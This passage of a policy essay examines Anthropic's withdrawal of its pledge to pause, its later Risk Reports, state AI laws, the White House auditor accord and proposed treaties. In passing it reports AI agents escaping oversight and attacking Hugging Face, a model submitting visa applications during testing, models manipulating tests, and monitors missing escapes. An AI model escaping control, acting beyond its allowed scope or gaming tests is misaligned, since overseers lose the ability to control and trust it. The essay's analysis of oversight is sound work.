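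Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it wrote that American policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards also seemed impossible for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

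The RAND report helps explain why Anthropic might fail to build a safeguard, but not why the company would then keep going instead of pausing, which it could do without anyone's help. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be right, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it promised to pause anyway. The withdrawal therefore reflects how the company weighs a pause against falling behind more than what it is able to do.

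### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old pledge also discouraged honesty about risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause for years, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt great pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

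Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cost a company 100. If the company conceals a threshold, outsiders have an even chance of discovering it, and discovery would cost the company 40. Concealment then costs 20 on average, which is less than the 100 for pausing, so a company that cared only about these costs would keep quiet. If declaring the threshold instead brought only extra reports and security work, at a cost of 5, the same company would declare it.

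Anthropic was already making such close calls. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to replace a junior researcher. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, the people making that judgement worked for the company that stood to lose from a different answer.

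However, removing the penalty also makes a declaration much less useful. If declaring that a model has crossed the threshold no longer triggers a pause, people will resent the declaration less and be more willing to make it, but they may also ignore it. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold. It argues that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk assessments more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

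### Whether it was ever a commitment

Some critics say Anthropic's staff presented the pledge as binding and that people relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He has since said he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed they could not change.

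Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that the company and many employees had made the policy sound much more ironclad than it was, that they deserved criticism for it, and that the pledge had played some role in recruiting. But he saw the policy as a way to prepare for regulation, since companies could test rules before governments made them law.

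Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and who made important decisions as a result. Such accounts would be the best evidence of harm, but they are hard to collect because people rarely publish their reasons for taking a job.

Other critics say that a promise its maker can rewrite was never a commitment. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders would think it wise when the time came, a condition the policy did not list. Karnofsky answers that rewriting the policy was difficult. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. The policy was therefore harder to change than the critics allow, but a year of internal argument is still a much smaller burden than a long pause.

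Both complaints can be true, because the text gave Anthropic a way out and some of its employees talked as if there were none. If outsiders judge a speaker mainly by whether its words match its conduct, what those employees said did more damage than the revision. Anthropic limited the damage by withdrawing the pledge openly, before it had said that any model had reached the higher thresholds. Even some harsh critics gave it credit for that.

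### Documented and predicted costs

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped the pause, but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer a third course, dropping the promise openly, explaining why and adding other measures. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they complain that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

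They also think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. These views are compatible. If the pledge had raised the chance of a pause from 5 to 15 per cent, for example, a pause would still have been unlikely, but losing those ten percentage points could matter a great deal if the model were dangerous enough.

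The best-documented harm is that some people now say they trust Anthropic's commitments less. Williams and Freund report this, and several critics have said so under their own names. Most of these critics follow AI safety closely, and some already distrusted the company. Nobody seems to have surveyed officials, employees or customers before and after the change, so how much trust the company has lost is unknown.

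Anthropic's finances show no obvious damage from the withdrawal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's October filing to go public, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at 3.9 billion dollars. This is weak evidence about trust, since most customers were paying for capable models and had little reason to want a pause.

Other harms are predictions. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Several had weakened or dropped their pledges by the middle of 2026. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since OpenAI had added its own escape clause ten months before Anthropic's change. Karnofsky thought regulators might either dismiss what companies say about safety as empty talk or conclude that companies cannot keep risks low without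 regulation.

Williams and Freund also conclude from Anthropic's reasoning that a company that cannot realistically slow down alone should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The two positions are consistent, and they leave the decision to competitors and governments.

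### How the new commitments have worked

Anthropic revised the policy twice in April and again in May. One change clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Another let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, according to the company's policy page, updated in December (Anthropic, 2026).

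The company has met some of its Roadmap goals. One was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for this and met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that staff work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable, though Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged the result.

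The Risk Reports have disclosed unflattering facts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risk. Such filters are part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promised to keep whatever its competitors did. A complicated safeguard may fail without the company noticing, which is less likely to happen with a pause.

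Outside reviewers have criticised the reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to change the report.

The terms of review still favour the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that when METR reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, although it made no redactions. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

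### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. At that rate, a year would produce 23.6 months' worth of progress,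 compared with 24 months at a factor of 2.

METR therefore thought that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out the doubt the company had expressed in private.

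On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader assessment, which the news agency AP (2026) summarised as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

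Five days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found the statement in an amendment to the share filing but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

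Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording its critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing more systematically whether its models are aligned. The company also recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

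The old policy would probably have demanded much more. Williams and Freund note that its highest research threshold used nearly the same measure, two years of progress in one. Karnofsky understood that threshold to require security against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without a pause or something close to it. In February he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Less than nine months later, Anthropic said it had met the new threshold. Because the wording has changed, the old threshold might not have been met on the same day, but the promise to pause would have faced a serious test very soon.

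These events give Karnofsky's argument mixed support. Anthropic declared the threshold met while the evidence was still uncertain, and it would have had strong reasons not to if a pause had followed. Yet the August report had already leaned towards the more reassuring answer in public, when no pause was at stake. Removing the penalty did not make the company fully candid, and an outside reviewer with access to the private report had to reveal how it differed from the public one.

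### Limits on military use

In the same week it released version 3.0, Anthropic kept two other promises, although doing so harmed it considerably. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. It said it did not intend to pursue either of the barred uses, but that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

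Anthropic refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for businesses that might let a foreign adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.

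Anthropic could enforce this line against the Pentagon's demand. The Pentagon had openly asked it to remove the limits, so Anthropic did not have to judge whether an ambiguous threshold had been crossed. It could refuse without anyone's permission, and refusing kept its models out of any new agreement that lacked the limits. It had less control over models it had already supplied, and Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used one in the strike on Iran. It also could not stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model elsewhere.

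The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep some of its commitments, but it does not show that the company would have paused. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because competitors would carry on without it. Competitors would also sell to the Pentagon without it, yet Anthropic held its position there. One explanation is that a long pause would have threatened its place among the leading developers, while losing even a powerful customer did not.

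## Ways to match commitments to means

Anyone who has promised more than they can or will deliver alone, as Anthropic did when it promised a pause, can reduce the promise or get help keeping it.

### Promising less

The simplest remedy is to promise only what the speaker can enforce. A lakeside town that can inspect only one outfall, for example, could limit its pledge to that outfall. A narrower promise requires less detection, authority and capacity to enforce and, like a modest inflation target, is easier to believe.

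A narrow line also shows adversaries what they can get away with. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais discusses this problem in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014). An adversary may take a very clear line as permission for everything short of it, but may misread a vague one. In a January 1950 speech, Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians still argue about whether the speech contributed to the invasion.

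The political scientist Dan Altman, in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), argues that states in a crisis put much of their effort into finding gains they can make without crossing the other side's red lines. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers flew food and coal over the blockade instead of shooting their way through, and the Soviets could have stopped the aircraft only by attacking them. Altman thinks lines are weakest when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify, so precision alone is not enough. Assad exploited an incomplete line when he switched to chlorine, which he did not have to declare.

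A speaker can try to keep others from going right up to a limit by leaving it vague. Suppose a factory gains a dollar for every litre of solvent it dumps and can dump up to 150 litres a day. If the town fines it 200 dollars for exceeding 100 litres, it dumps exactly 100. If the town instead keeps the limit secret, and the factory thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, each litre above 50 earns the factory 1 dollar but raises the chance of a fine by one percentage point, an average loss of 2 dollars. The factory therefore stops at 50.

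With a fine of 40 dollars, each extra litre would add only 40 cents to the expected cost, so the factory would dump all 150 litres. It would do the same under the published limit, because it would gain 110 dollars after the fine, compared with 100 dollars if it stopped at the limit. In this example, vagueness strengthens deterrence only when the penalty is heavy. Critics who say that vague lines deter little are therefore right about speakers who lack the means to enforce them, and those speakers have the most reason to be vague.

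Alliance treaties are vague about the response. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Governments have still taken the treaty seriously, though American troops in Europe probably did more for its credibility than the text.

Vagueness has the opposite effect in a promise about the speaker's own conduct, because the people relying on the promise bear the uncertainty.

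### Escape clauses and public goals

An escape clause lets a speaker make a stronger promise than it could keep in every circumstance. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argued that such clauses make trade agreements easier to sign and more durable, provided using one carries a penalty. Suppose keeping a limit costs a company $3 million in an ordinary year and $12 million in a bad one. If using the clause is free, the company will use it every year. If using it costs $5 million, the company will use it only in bad years. If using it costs $20 million, the company will never use it and may refuse to sign.

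Trade agreements can require a government that raises emergency tariffs to compensate its partners. The clauses in AI companies' frameworks impose no comparable penalty. Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's current one also left each company to judge whether a competitor's behaviour had triggered its clause. A better clause would depend on something outsiders could observe, such as a regulator's finding that a competitor had released a model without certain safeguards. Even that clause would protect the public least when competition is most intense, because it would still depend on what competitors do.

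Public goals, like those in Anthropic's Roadmap, go further and drop the promise. The speaker says what it will try to do and reports how it went. The Bank of England has worked partly this way since 1997. Its governor must write an open letter to the chancellor whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The letter carries no penalty, but the government sets the target and a separate statistics office measures the result. Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, so a good grade is much less informative.

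### Turning a framework into a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks the commitments in its framework now also breaks the law. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar design.

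| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
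| Who can sue for the penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

SB 53 mainly adds authority. It also helps with detection by protecting employees who report serious dangers and by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework. The law does not specify how safe models must be. A framework must cover certain subjects, including security for model weights, but the company chooses its own thresholds.

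The penalties look too small to change a major decision. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was 3.9 billion dollars, or about 21 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation equals a little over an hour of that cash flow. Delaying a release by a week could easily cost more than a hundred times that penalty. A court might find many violations in one episode, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and demands for internal documents. Still, a company that cared only about the fine would pay it, as the factory owner did under the cap.

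The law also raises the penalty for breaking a framework but does little to discourage a company from rewriting it. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore write a vaguer framework or keep its more ambitious promises elsewhere. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the pause from the voluntary policy.

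### Suing over what a company said

States can use older laws against deception to enforce a pledge. A state doesn't need a statute about AI to sue a company for misleading the public, and it can compare the company's conduct with the pledge.

California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the unfair competition law lets the state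 rely on violations of other statutes. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The dispute also shows that authority helps little without detection. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, as METR and similar groups have told Congress. If the company's own monitors miss an escape, there may be no record of it to subpoena.

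Private lawyers have sued too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

If California wins, companies will have more reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make fewer of them, because a company can't mislead anyone about testing it has never described. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish some safety information. Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models whether they sign or not.

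### Whether the state laws will survive

Congress could override the state laws and has considered doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Duball reported at the end of September 2026 that Congress remained at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation, which left the state laws in place. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

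OpenAI says it wants Congress to act. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the company had supported. A binding rule would help a company that wants to be careful, because its competitors could not gain an advantage by being less careful. But OpenAI risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes, so the request is weak evidence of what it would accept. The company also endorsed four more California bills after the legislature had passed them, including some it had previously declined to support, which is somewhat better evidence.

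### Hiring outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. It asked for internal controls and outside audits but set no dates. In early December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

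The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a signatory that ignores it, so a company can miss these dates without penalty under its terms. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

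A company that ignored the accord could still face consequences. If it falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, California could sue it for deception. The administration could also withhold contracts or favours. It had shown that spring that it was willing to punish a developer, but it punished Anthropic for keeping a limit that the government disliked. Such pressure depends on what officials want at the time, so it is a poor guarantee that companies will keep any particular promise.

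Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force in charge of the accord has since told companies to report and fix rogue behaviour, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Its leaders said late reports and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting that formally began its work. The government has therefore drawn a red line without saying what it will do when somebody crosses it. A reporting system that one of the leaders is building should help with detection, but other companies will notice if one reports an incident two months late and nothing happens.

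An auditor can detect broken commitments if it has enough access and independence. The accord's signatories hire their own auditors, and Stan found no deadline for finishing an audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies usually chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report that a factory's emissions were just below the legal limit when they were really higher. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

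AI companies could adopt the same arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. But few people can assess an advanced model, and the companies would have to show them valuable secrets. AB 1405, one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed, would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Gujarat also had a pollution regulator that could close a factory, and the accord has no equivalent. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

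### Promising to stop if others do

In their July 2026 appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", AI developers asked the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the appeal's wording.

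Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that September that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". He later proposed that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do. According to *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026), developers would stay below those limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

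An AI company can more easily keep a promise to stop if others stop than a promise to stop alone, because it does not have to fall behind. But the conditional promise may never take effect, since if every company waits for the rest, all of them can keep their word while none slows down. Critics can fairly say that such a promise commits a company to little, though OpenAI has also accepted some delay on its own.

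Once companies have agreed to hold back, detection can do some of the work of a penalty. Suppose each of two companies earns 5 a month while both respect a limit. A company that secretly breaks it earns 8 a month until the other finds out. Then both race, and each earns 2 a month. Over two years an honest company earns 120. One whose cheating comes to light after t months earns

8t + 2(24 − t) = 48 + 6t,

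which is more than 120 only if t is greater than 12. Cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than a year, even though nobody imposes a fine.

The example assumes that the honest company can catch up after it discovers the cheating. If six secret months gave the cheat a decisive lead, for example because its models had begun to improve themselves, finding out in the seventh month would be too late. The companies would then have to accept nearly continuous monitoring by rivals or outsiders.

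Common limits would also need shared methods of measurement. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, and Pachocki's proposal requires a second judgement about how well people understand the models. Fauchet asks whether companies, governments or an independent body would check compliance. American companies might need assurance that antitrust authorities would not treat an agreement to hold back products as collusion. Any company that refused to join could carry on as before.

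Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would require developers to slow or pause specified work. Examples include a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that both countries prefer to comply.

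The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that works against money laundering, cannot fine a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. An international AI body could use the same method if chip suppliers or cloud companies were willing to act on its lists. The method would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China.

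### Counting the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to supply all the missing means of enforcement at once in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit.

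Inspectors can count chips, even though they can't see a computing operation. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. The treaty's members would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building.

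An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to pass the lower one. That cap would therefore make it slow to train a banned model in secret, but it would not stop someone from secretly training a model that required approval.

Better training methods would also weaken the limits. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take slightly more than 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, although detecting forbidden research is much harder than counting chips.

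| Proposal | Detection | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Left to a future framework | Requested from governments | Requested from governments |
| Pachocki's common limits | Not settled | None over companies that stay out | Members can resume work if another cheats |
| Wagman's warning signs | Agreed indicators, imperfectly verified | Each government at home | Costs for cheating, still to be chosen |
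| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Chip tracking, inspections, spies and whistleblowers | A council led by the United States and China | Control over chips, and sanctions |

The treaty is the most complete of these designs, and it requires the largest concessions. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and both it and China would have to let inspectors into valuable facilities. The draft's plan for enforcement is also more convincing for other countries than for these two. Together, they could cut almost anyone else off from advanced chips. If one of them cheated, the other could impose sanctions, restart its own work or threaten sabotage, but restarting work or threatening sabotage might destroy the agreement.

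Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. They propose building up to it in stages, and governments could start on verification before they agree on limits. Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, built a worldwide network of monitoring stations even though the treaty is still not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so since 1996. The stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests but had no power to prevent further tests.
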